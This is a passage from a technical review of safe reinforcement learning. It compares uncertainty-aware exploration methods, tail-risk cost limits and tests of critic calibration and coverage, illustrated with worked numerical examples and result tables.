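Uncertainty can also encourage an agent to try an action, as model uncertainty does in ActSafe and SBSRL. COX-Q, the method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, uses uncertainty this way without a dynamics model. It has several quantile critics for reward, as well as the quantile cost critics described in the first section. For each quantile, COX-Q calculates the mean and standard deviation across the critics. It then adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean for rewards and subtracts a multiple from the mean for costs. If the cost critics' estimates of a quantile have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, a multiple of 1 gives an optimistic cost of 6.

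The agent explores by shifting the action its policy proposes. If the predicted cost is within the limit, it shifts the action towards a higher optimistic estimate of the reward. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it shifts the action in a direction that it estimates will neither lower the reward nor raise the cost.

COX-Q then limits the size of the shift. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the mean predicted cost is 7 and each unit of shift adds 6 to the predicted cost. The agent can shift by at most (10 − 7)/6 = 0.5. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it, the agent doesn't shift at all.

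This limit uses the critics' mean cost, with no margin for their disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty therefore affects where the agent explores but doesn't make the limit stricter. According to the paper, the limit can't control costs when the critics are wrong, especially early in training.

COX-Q partly compensates by pooling the quantiles from all its cost critics and discarding the lowest ones, which raises the average. For example, removing the two lowest values from 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12 raises the mean from 4 to 6.7. This correction is the same size however much data the agent has. Training every critic on the pooled quantiles also tends to make them alike, so they may agree about unfamiliar actions because of their shared training rather than because they have learned about those actions from data.

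In four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the limit, while other methods that reuse old data exceeded it in at least one task. In navigation tasks with occasional hazards, its exploration rule made little difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of the early steps, and the critics underestimated costs early in training, so the agent still exceeded the limit. The paper concludes that this underestimation is a bigger problem than the exploration rule when costs are rare.

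The trade-off is clearer in the driving experiments. The table compares COX-Q with ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration, and CAL, which estimates cost cautiously and does not explore optimistically. Each cell gives the number of collisions and off-road events during training, then the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes.

| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
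|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544, then 186 | 3,215, then 97 | 1,665, then 99 |
| Intersection | 739, then 23 | 3,589, then 18 | 1,123, then 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675, then 36 | 3,837, then 28 | 1,794, then 21 |

The cost limit removed about half to two-thirds of the unsafe events that optimistic exploration caused during training. CAL still had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, but its final policies collided nearly twice as often as COX-Q's. Optimistic exploration may therefore be worthwhile in a simulator, where training collisions do no harm, but a poor choice on a real road. These results come from one training run per method, and CAL used a different kind of critic.

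### Limits on the tail of the cost

Another group of methods replaces the expected cost in the Lagrangian objective with the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at level ε is the mean cost of the fraction ε of episodes with the highest cost. If the CVaR at 10 percent is at most 25, then at most 10 percent of episodes can cost more than 25.

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the CVaR, which it calculates by assuming that the total cost is normally distributed. The worst tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Tetteh and Fleming's policy from the first section has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and zero otherwise, so its mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The normal formula gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true value is 100.

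A later version learns the quantiles of the cost instead of assuming a normal distribution, but it still sets the penalty weight on cost from the critic's estimate. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, point out that if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution early in training, the weight stays too low. Their method, SL-SAC, sets the weight from the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes. This avoids the critic's errors, but the agent has to experience bad episodes before the weight can adjust to them. The sample is also small, since the worst tenth of 50 episodes is only five.

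The critic's estimate still determines the gradient used to train the policy. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most δ/√ε. This bound is larger than δ because the tail contains only a fraction ε of the quantiles, and the error can be concentrated there. With a quantile error of 2 and ε = 0.1, the CVaR could be wrong by as much as 6.3.

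SL-SAC also represents epistemic uncertainty, but only about rewards. It trains several reward critics with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each weight update so that the critics' weights spread over plausible values instead of converging on a single value. When Keswani and colleagues tried the same noise on the cost critic, its quantiles became unstable and the agent broke its cost limit. The final method therefore uses a single cost critic without this noise, and it adds no extra caution for unfamiliar actions.

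On ten simulated tasks with a limit of 25, SL-SAC had the lowest average cost in seven, including one tie. But the method is meant to control the tail of the cost distribution, and the main results table reports averages, so these results don't directly test whether it does.

The same CVaR calculation can describe epistemic uncertainty when applied across models rather than episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains an ensemble to predict the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, then uses CVaR to combine the predictions cautiously. If five networks estimate failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, their mean is 0.08 and the average of the worst two is 0.175. With a tolerance of 0.1, the choice between these two rules changes the decision, because the mean is within the tolerance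 and the worst-two average exceeds it.

### Cantelli's inequality applied to random cost

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, present Canary, which limits the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a level ℓ. Canary requires

μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ ℓ,

where ε is the allowed probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost. With ε = 0.02, the square root is 7. This is the same inequality that Mitta and colleagues use in Risk-aware Cautious RL, but there σ measured uncertainty about a risk and shrank as data accumulated. In Canary, σ measures how much the cost varies between episodes, and more data only make its value more precise.

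The difference can reverse decisions. Suppose a crash costs 100 and nothing else has a cost, with ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.02. The next table compares two policies, one with no crashes in 18 episodes and the other with 1,000 crashes in 100,000 episodes. The last column assumes a uniform prior.

| Policy | Estimated μ + 7σ | Canary's condition | Chance that the crash probability exceeds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
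| 18 episodes, no crashes | 0 | met | 68% |
| 100,000 episodes, 1,000 crashes | 70.6 | not met | practically zero |

Canary's condition accepts the policy that is probably too dangerous and rejects the one that is almost certainly safe enough. It makes the first error because the observed costs don't vary, and the second because the inequality allows for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess note that their bound on violations during training leaves out errors in the estimated moments, and those errors are greatest when data are scarce.

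Canary instead provides a steadier training signal. With 100 episodes and an allowed violation probability of 0.02, a method that counts violations learns from about two episodes. The mean and variance draw on every episode with any cost. This helps when most episodes have some cost, such as energy use, but not when the only cost comes from rare crashes, because the few failures still provide the whole signal.

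Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks, running each task 30 times. The share of runs that met the 2 percent limit, averaged over the second half of training, was 100, 87 and 87 percent. For a similar method that limits CVaR, it was 0, 87 and 53 percent. Canary had a lower reward in all three tasks, for example 81 compared with 123 in a task where a walking robot must save its battery.

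In the battery task, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Canary requires 7, but the limit still held because the inequality is so loose. A normal distribution would put the chance of a violation at around one in a billion. The actual rate was about two million times higher, which is strong evidence against setting tail limits with a normal formula.

### Keeping both distributions

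An agent could avoid both errors in the crash example if it kept a belief about the whole cost distribution. It could then accept a policy only if it were at least 90 percent confident that the crash probability is at most 0.02. It would reject the policy with 18 episodes, because the 90 percent quantile of its belief about the crash probability is 0.114, and accept the policy with 100,000 episodes.

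*Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) shows how to learn such a belief for rewards. Its method, Bayesian Moment Learning, represents the random return Z by its moments, the averages of Z, Z² and higher powers. For each state and action, the agent keeps a belief about these moments, which describe the randomness of the return. The spread of the belief measures how uncertain the agent is about them.

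Moments are convenient because the agent can update them one step at a time. If the next state's return has first moment m₁ and second moment m₂, then after a reward r and a discount γ the new moments are

r + γm₁ and r² + 2rγm₁ + γ²m₂.

The agent doesn't know m₁ and m₂ exactly, so it averages the update over its belief about them and approximates the result with a distribution of the original form.

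The agent scores each action by its mean return minus a multiple of the return's standard deviation. It then adds a bonus for the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning the action's true score. Suppose one action has a known score of 5, and the other is equally likely to have a score of 0 or 8. The second action's mean score is only 4, but it has a one-half chance of being better by 3, so its bonus is 1.5 and its total is 5.5, and the agent tries it. If the true score is 0, the bonus disappears and the agent returns to the first action.

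Randomness in the return permanently lowers an action's score, but uncertainty about the score makes the action worth trying until the agent has learned enough. In simulations of a standard risk-taking task, the method outperformed a comparable one that learned the moments without tracking uncertainty about them.

A safety method couldn't adopt this exploration rule unchanged, because the bonus ignores the harm a trial might do. Early in training, the approximation also lets the agent draw impossible combinations of moments, with a negative variance. Zaghw and colleagues let these draws raise the action's score, because treating the variance as zero made the agent too pessimistic to explore. This fault matters more for safety, since with a cost limit the same choice could make an action look safer because the agent knows little about it.

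## Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted

Every method so far depends on an estimate of risk, and most also use some measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Either can be wrong, so a designer has three things to find out:

- Calibration: do actions with an estimated risk of 5 percent fail about 5 percent of the time?
- Coverage: when the agent is 90 percent confident that p lies below some value, is it right about 90 percent of the time?
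- Discrimination: is the uncertainty higher where the risk estimate is further from the truth?

A critic can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins by predicted risk and, in each bin, compares the average prediction with the share of actions that failed. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

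The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. It improves both when the predictions are better calibrated and when they separate dangerous actions from safe ones more clearly. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe outcome, with ties counting as half.

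The next table compares three critics on a task where 5 percent of actions fail.

| Critic's predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for every action that fails, 0.2 for the rest | 0.22 | 0.056 | 1 |

The second critic misses every failure, yet its Brier score is only slightly worse than the first critic's, because the score is an average over outcomes that are mostly safe. The third critic has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it would make a perfect gate with a threshold of 0.3.

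The choice of bins also matters when failures are rare. Ten bins of equal width put every prediction below 0.1 in the same bin. If a critic predicts 0.001 for half the actions and 0.099 for the other half, and each action fails 5 percent of the time, its ECE is zero. The bins therefore need to be narrow around the tolerance.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predicted from camera images whether a vehicle would be safe a set number of frames later. They recalibrated their networks by using held-out data to fit a function that converts raw scores into probabilities. For one network on a simulated racing car, this lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.008 at 60 frames ahead and from 0.139 to 0.009 at 180 frames. Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but it did not make the network much better at recognising danger. Its yes/no predictions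 labelled 27 percent of the unsafe cases as safe at 60 frames and 54 percent at 180, even though it was about equally well calibrated at both distances.

The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE when both are computed on the same predictions. For the same type of network on a pole-balancing task, Mao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.74 before recalibration, so the Brier score should be at least 0.55, but they report 0.19. The two figures can't describe the same predictions under the paper's definitions, so the racing car results are safer to rely on.

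AUROC can also test whether uncertainty is higher where the estimate is wrong. The tester labels each estimate as right or wrong and ranks them all by uncertainty. Suppose two wrong estimates have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong estimate with a right one, and the wrong estimate has the higher uncertainty in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so SEVI's AUROC of 0.94 under shifted conditions would be the same if every variance were ten times larger.

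Deciding which estimates are wrong is harder, because a failure after a predicted risk of 5 percent may just be bad luck. The tester therefore has to compare the prediction with a measured failure probability.

### Testing the spread

An agent's mean predictions can be calibrated even when the spread of its beliefs is wrong. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement, epistemic calibration, under which actions with the same mean predicted probability of failure must fail equally often, whatever the spread. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with a narrow belief and 1,000 with a wide one, all with a mean of 0.05. If 20 of the first group and 80 of the second fail, the overall rate is 5 percent and the predictions look perfectly calibrated by the ordinary test. Separating the groups shows that the agent underestimates the risk where it is uncertain, which is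 the error a safety margin is supposed to correct.

However, this test doesn't check the size of the spread. If we doubled every standard deviation and kept the means, the predictions would still pass. In Hoarau's restatement, the reported variance must match the squared error of the individual predictions around the group's failure rate. These two quantities are equal for any distribution with the correct mean.

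To check the size of the uncertainty, the tester needs more than one outcome from the same state, because beliefs about the probability of safety that have the same mean give different predictions only for repeated attempts. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's predictions with several independent outcomes for each input.

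To test a safety critic, the tester could take 10,000 simulated states with a predicted risk of 0.05 and run the action twice from each. If the true risk is 0.05 in every state, about 25 states will produce two failures. If the risk varies across states according to the earlier Beta(1, 19) belief, about 48 will. The share of states with two failures estimates the mean of p², and subtracting the square of the mean of p gives the variance of p. Ahdritz and colleagues show that more outcomes per state reveal more of the distribution's shape. They also note that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once. A real robot has a similar problem because it can rarely return to exactly the same state.

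A coverage test needs even more runs. The tester could pick 200 state-action pairs, record the agent's 90 percent upper bound for each, then run each action 2,000 times with the follow-up policy fixed. At a true risk of 0.05, the estimate of p would have a standard error of about 0.005. If the bounds are correct, p should fall below the bound in about 180 of the 200 cases, though anything from 172 to 188 is within normal variation. These 400,000 runs are practical only in a simulator, so the test can't show that the bounds hold where the simulator is wrong.

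Overall coverage can hide dangerous failures. If the bounds hold in all of 180 easy cases but none of 20 hard ones, coverage is still 90 percent. The tester should therefore measure coverage separately for actions near the tolerance and for actions the agent would allow. They should also check how wide the bounds are, because an agent can get perfect coverage by always giving an upper bound of 1.

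### Counting trials without a failure

For a single policy, the designer can ignore the belief and count trials. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk above 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p = 0.01:

n ≥ log 0.05/log 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The designer needs 299 trials without a failure for a limit of 0.01, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.001. One failure raises the first requirement to 473 trials.

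An attempt at Shithil and Liu's USB task lasts up to 12 seconds. Without counting resets, 299 full-length attempts would take about an hour, and 2,995 would take about ten hours. Shithil and Liu tested each final policy 50 times, which would only rule out risks above about 5.8 percent even if no unsafe events occurred.

A safe policy can easily fail such a test. A policy with a true risk of 0.005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a policy needs a risk of about 0.00035 or less. A belief that shares evidence between similar states can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the states are similar in risk, and a few hundred trials may be too few to check that.

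### How exploration distorts the data

An agent's own records are a poor test set, partly because they contain no outcomes for actions the agent refused to take. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that person. A model trained on bail records has to extrapolate to defendants whom judges never release, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the extrapolation may be wrong.

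Suppose a gate allows 800 of 1,000 proposed actions, and eight of them fail. The records would be the same whether the 200 refused actions would have failed at that same 1 percent rate or at 40 percent, because they were never carried out. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends giving every candidate action a minimum chance of being carried out. Choosing at random among the allowed actions isn't enough, because the refused ones still have no chance of being carried out.

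If the gate carries out ten of the 200 refused actions, or 5 percent, each one represents 20. Four failures among the ten would suggest 80 among the 200. But with only ten trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, and the test has already caused four failures. Where failures do serious damage, the designer has to run the refused actions in a simulator instead.

Replacing an action can also make the critic's training data misleading. Suppose the policy steers towards a wall and the gate brakes instead. If the log pairs the steering command with the safe result, the critic learns that steering into walls is safe. According to *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critic trained on the executed actions learns the value of the policy and filter together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also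 recommends training on the executed actions, but adds that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter.

Correct logging doesn't guarantee useful data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained only on a safety policy's actions. If that policy never grasps a bag, the training data includes almost nothing about what happens when the robot drags one along a table, which the critic will have to evaluate.

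Old records also describe the risk under an old policy. To test the current critic, the designer needs new runs with the current policy.

Neighbouring steps aren't independent either. With a 50-step horizon, the last 50 steps before a crash are all labelled unsafe, so ten 100-step runs with one crash among them contain 50 unsafe labels that all come from the same failure. If the tester splits the data by step, nearly identical steps from that crash end up in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by whole runs avoids this.

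Finally, a critic trained on its own predictions can agree with itself and be wrong. The Bellman error is the difference between the critic's estimate for one step and the target it computes from the next. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that

Bellman error = error now − γ · (average error at the next step).

The Bellman error compares a critic's risk estimate at one step with its own estimate at the next, so errors in the same direction mostly cancel. If γ = 0.99 and a critic underestimates the risk by 0.1 at every step along a safe stretch, its Bellman error there is only 0.001. Missing data make the problem worse. If a recovery policy always stops the robot before the edge of a table, the data don't include what happens at the edge. The critic can then assign zero risk to both the edge and the approach to it and still have no Bellman error.

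In standard simulated tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors but less accurate values than networks trained by an iterative method. Comparing the critic with the outcomes of complete runs avoids this problem. For a discounted critic, a failure k steps later should count as γᵏ, because yes/no labels would make an accurate critic look too optimistic. The critic can also be trained on such outcomes from the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does this, labelling each state by whether it led to a failure within the horizon.

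### Recalibrating while the policy changes

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path, and a tester records the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs. The 95th smallest error is a 95 percent bound for the next run, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The method works for any predictor but requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The bound applies to the pedestrian's position, not to the agent's belief about p.

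Mao and colleagues apply the idea to the gap between predicted and observed safety rates. They aimed for 95 percent coverage and measured 96 to 98.5 percent across three tasks, with average bounds of 0.04 to 0.09. The result assumes independent runs and a fixed controller. It also applies to the average over a group of predictions, so it doesn't bound the error for any single action. A bound of 0.09 is nearly as large as the tolerance of 0.1 used in many of the examples here.

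When the agent updates its policy, the old and new runs are no longer exchangeable. For example, if a car drives closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may walk differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps each plan fixed while collecting new runs, computes a new bound, and adds a margin for how much the next plan could change the pedestrian's path. If the bound is 0.8 metres and the next plan could shift the path by at most 0.2 metres, that plan allows for 1 metre.

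The method needs a starting plan known to be safe and a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react, which a designer would have to know or estimate. It also needs at least 600 runs per update to give a usable bound for a 5 percent failure probability and 95 percent confidence in the calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) instead adjusts its error bound as the agent acts, but its safety result assumes that the adjustment keeps the error rate near its target.

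*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses conformal methods to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. It caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The new policy's most likely action, which the safe policy chooses only 1 percent of the time, drops from 60 to 7 percent.

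To choose β, the method reweights past losses to estimate the risk of each capped policy, and assumes the worst possible loss for the next action. It raises β from a low value and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The method needs no model of the environment, but it needs a safe starting policy, known action probabilities and situations that arise with constant frequencies. The last condition fails for a robot whose actions lead it into new states, unless the designer treats a whole run as a single action.

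In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80 percent of the designs were infeasible without this control. Moderate control slightly improved the best designs, but only at tolerances above 60 percent. Tolerances that high are acceptable when a failure wastes a design, but useless when it means a crash.

The guarantee also covers only the risk averaged over calibrations, with an extra term for how sensitive β is to a single observation. An average of 5 percent could mean no risk after nine calibrations out of ten and a 50 percent risk after the tenth. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim instead to limit the chance that the selected policy's risk exceeds the tolerance. They estimate how far the method might underestimate the risk of any candidate, and use a high quantile of that error as a margin. With a tolerance of 0.05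 and a margin of 0.02, a candidate needs an estimated risk of 0.03 or less.

This deals with the selection problem because the margin covers all the candidates at once. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it is weakest early in learning, when it is most needed. It also assumes a finite list of candidates and a known safe policy to fall back on.

### Checks before and during exploration

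A practical procedure could combine these tests as follows:

1. Fix the event, the horizon and the follow-up policy, then divide the recorded runs into separate sets for training, recalibration and testing.
2. In a simulator, measure p for a sample of states and actions, including some near the tolerance and some that the gate would refuse. Use them to check coverage and whether uncertainty is higher where the estimate is wrong.
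3. Set the thresholds on the recalibration set and use the test set once.
4. During exploration, save each prediction before the agent acts, along with the proposed action, the executed action and the policy version.
5. Regularly add up the predicted risks of the executed actions and compare the total with the number of failures. If 500 separate runs have predicted risks that add up to 5 and 12 of them fail, an accurate critic would do that badly only about 0.5 percent of the time. The agent should then stop exploring until the designer has found the cause.
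6. After each large policy update, freeze the policy, collect new runs and repeat the calibration test.

The next table lists common problems that these checks can reveal.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops exploring | The prior rules out every untried action; refused actions provide no data; the agent repeats one familiar action, as in the "stay" example | Calculate the bound for an untried action; count how often the agent has tried each action; run refused actions in a simulator |
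| The gate intervenes constantly | Thresholds come from an older policy; the critic counts outcome randomness as missing data; the recovery policy hands back control in the same dangerous place | Record which threshold triggers each intervention; test the gate on recent runs; look for rapid switching |
| Failures occur where uncertainty is low | Ensemble members share an error; the spread was measured after the sigmoid, which hides it near 0 and 1, as Kahn and colleagues warned; the log credits a recovery's result to the refused action | Compare predictions with complete runs; measure the spread in logits; inspect the logged actions |
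| Uncertainty doesn't fall with data | The regulariser sets it, as Shen and colleagues found for evidential classifiers; new data come from other regions; outcomes are random | Train on 10, 50 and 100 percent of the data from one region; repeat with an action whose outcome is random |

Constant intervention is the hardest of these to interpret, because the interventions may be justified. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, the thresholds stayed fixed during training and the intervention rate fell as the policy improved. If the rate stays high, the designer can run a sample of the refused actions in a simulator. The gate is too strict if few of them fail, but if many fail, the policy is still proposing dangerous actions. Loosening the thresholds would then let it carry them out.

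## Conditions under which the uncertainty helps

An agent that adds a margin for uncertainty allows fewer actions than one that doesn't, and allowing fewer actions often reduces failures by itself. A lower failure rate therefore doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate helped. The right control is an equally cautious agent that ignores the uncertainty, such as one that uses a point estimate with a lower risk tolerance.

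### Matching the caution

The uncertainty helps only if it changes how the agent ranks actions by risk and the new ranking is better. Suppose an agent allows an action if μ + kσ is at most the tolerance. If σ is the same for every action, the agent could allow exactly the same actions by lowering the tolerance by kσ and comparing it with μ alone. A lower tolerance is also enough if the margin varies between actions but leaves their ranking unchanged. In the self-driving system with a table of Beta beliefs, for example, each mean corresponds to exactly one number of demonstrations. A quantile rule would rank the entries just as the mean does, so lowering the tolerance on the mean would have the same effect.

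For example, suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, and a critic assesses them as follows.

| Actions | Number | Estimated risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 600 | 0.02 | low |
| Familiar and harder | 200 | 0.06 | low |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 0.04 | high |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a gate that uses only the estimates allows every action. The designer can make it more cautious by lowering the tolerance to 0.05, which blocks the harder actions, or by adding a margin for uncertainty, which blocks the unfamiliar ones. Either change blocks 200 actions. The next table gives the expected number of failures if the estimates for familiar actions are correct and blocked actions do no harm.

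| Gate | Unfamiliar actions really fail 15% of the time | Unfamiliar actions really fail 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 54 | 32 |
| Lower tolerance | 42 | 20 |
| Margin for uncertainty | 24 | 24 |

The margin is much better than the lower tolerance if the critic underestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions, and slightly worse if it doesn't. The two perform equally well when unfamiliar actions fail 6 percent of the time.

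To run this comparison on a robot, an experimenter has to make two gates intervene equally often. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) offer a convenient way to do this in *ThriftyDAgger*, which they developed for imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying a person. Their robot asks the person to take over when a state is too unfamiliar or success looks too unlikely. The designer chooses a target rate, such as 5 percent of steps, and the method sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. With two triggers at 5 percent each, the robot could ask for help on up to 10 percent of steps. For a fair comparison with a risk-only gate, the experimenter would therefore have to adjust the thresholds until the totals match, and repeat this as the policy changes.

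### A constant in place of the uncertainty

Kahn and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty term made a robot safer because it was a good estimate, or only because it made the robot slower. In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder, using a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. They ran each experiment five times per setting, with 20 rounds of training and 20 flights per round. The uncertainty-aware version added a multiple of the networks' standard deviation to the logit of the collision probability, while the control added a constant.

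Constant margins of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and the quadrotor performed its task less well than with no margin. A constant margin of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. With the uncertainty term, the designer could choose between several intermediate compromises by changing its multiplier.

The size of these constants helps explain the result. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds of a collision by about 2.7, and adding 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. If the network's logit is −5, a constant of 10 already raises the predicted probability to 0.993, so a constant of 100 should make little further difference. Since it made a large difference, the logits were probably often well below −10. A constant large enough to offset these logits pushes the predicted probability of a collision close to 1 in every direction, so the robot can only slow down everywhere.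 By contrast, the standard deviation raises the estimate mainly where the networks disagree.

Raising the penalty for a collision didn't make training safer either when the robot ignored uncertainty. We would also expect this from an overconfident network, because multiplying a predicted collision probability of 0.00001 by 100 still gives only 0.001.

This is good evidence that the uncertainty did more than slow the robot down. The main gap is that Kahn and colleagues didn't test any constants between 10 and 100, which might have given a better compromise.

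Their tests on real robots didn't include the constant, so the smaller number of collisions there is consistent with either explanation. The real quadrotor had a target speed of 1.6 metres per second and started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. Over five runs per setting, the uncertainty-aware version was still slower at the end of training.

### Risk, uncertainty or both

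Shithil and Liu compared three gates for SEVI, their method with an evidential safety critic. The first switched to the recovery policy when the estimated risk was too high, the second when the epistemic variance was too high, and the third when either was. All three used the same recovery policy. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Task | Risk alone | Risk or uncertainty | Reduction |
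|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | 234 | 154 | 34.2% |
| Fitting a nut | 360 | 310 | 13.9% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 32 | 15 | 53.1% |
| Total | 626 | 479 | 23.5% |

The 23.5 percent reduction is in total events, so the nut task, which had the most events and the smallest improvement, influences it most. The combined gate had 31.1 percent fewer events than the uncertainty-only gate, which implies that the uncertainty-only gate had about 695, more than the risk-only gate. A single-estimate critic had 613, so SEVI's critic was no better than a simpler one until the gate used its uncertainty.

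The combined gate also reduced unsafe events on the USB task with two kinds of recovery. They fell from 32 to 16 when the robot had to back away from an unintended contact, and from 33 to 15 when it had to free itself from a stuck position. Each figure is an average of three runs.

The combined gate is more cautious by design. At the same risk threshold, it blocks every action that the risk-only gate would block, and some others. Shithil and Liu don't compare the gates at equal intervention rates, which they could do by lowering the risk-only gate's threshold until it intervenes as often as the combined gate.

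Two other results suggest that extra caution isn't the whole explanation. On the USB task, the final success rate rose from 66 to 83 percent when the gate used uncertainty, although needless interventions would tend to hinder learning. In the separate prediction tests under shifted conditions, the critic with uncertainty detected slightly more unsafe USB runs than the same critic without it (57 compared with 54 percent) and passed many more safe ones (91 compared with 64 percent). Adding a second trigger to an otherwise unchanged gate could only have increased false alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds. Even so, the version with uncertainty was better at distinguishing safe runs from unsafe ones.

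### RACER's ablations

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a car to drive fast over rough ground. It uses several critics, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. It pools these distributions and trains the policy to raise the average of the worst part of the pool, such as the worst tenth. Suppose four critics predict a return of 10 for certain for some action, while a fifth predicts an even chance of 0 or 10. The pool then has a 10 percent chance of 0, so its mean is 9 but its worst tenth averages 0, and training steers the policy away from the action even though only one critic predicts a possible low return.

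RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics become confident that faster driving is safe. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed. The next table gives failures during training and final speed in metres per second, averaged over five runs. SAC is a standard learning algorithm without these safety features, and the cheetah is a simulated running robot that must stay upright.

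| Version | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 failures, 5.87 | 363 failures, 4.23 | 152 failures, 7.67 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 failures, 6.10 | 165 failures, 4.60 | 23 failures, 9.49 |
| RACER without the adaptive limit | 108 failures, 6.92 | 152 failures, 4.67 | 26 failures, 9.35 |
| Full RACER | 69 failures, 6.81 | 100 failures, 4.59 | 11 failures, 9.61 |

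In the driving tasks, adding epistemic uncertainty reduced failures by 43 percent on flat ground and 39 percent on bumpy ground. The difference for the cheetah is too noisy to interpret, with 11 ± 12 failures compared with 23 ± 19. In both driving tasks, the version without epistemic uncertainty already achieved about three quarters of the full reduction in failures relative to SAC.

The final speeds were no lower with epistemic uncertainty, which is some evidence that plain caution doesn't explain the reduction in failures. But the failures happened throughout training and these speeds are only from the end, so the full method may have driven more slowly earlier. Stachowicz and Levine also varied how much of the tail RACER considers, and found that extreme caution reduced speed sharply. A matched control would adjust this setting to make the version without epistemic uncertainty more cautious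 until it had only 69 failures on flat ground, then compare the speeds.

On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures during training and SAC had four. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two of SAC's. These numbers are very small, and the comparison tests all of RACER's parts together.

### Uncertainty that differs between actions and follows errors

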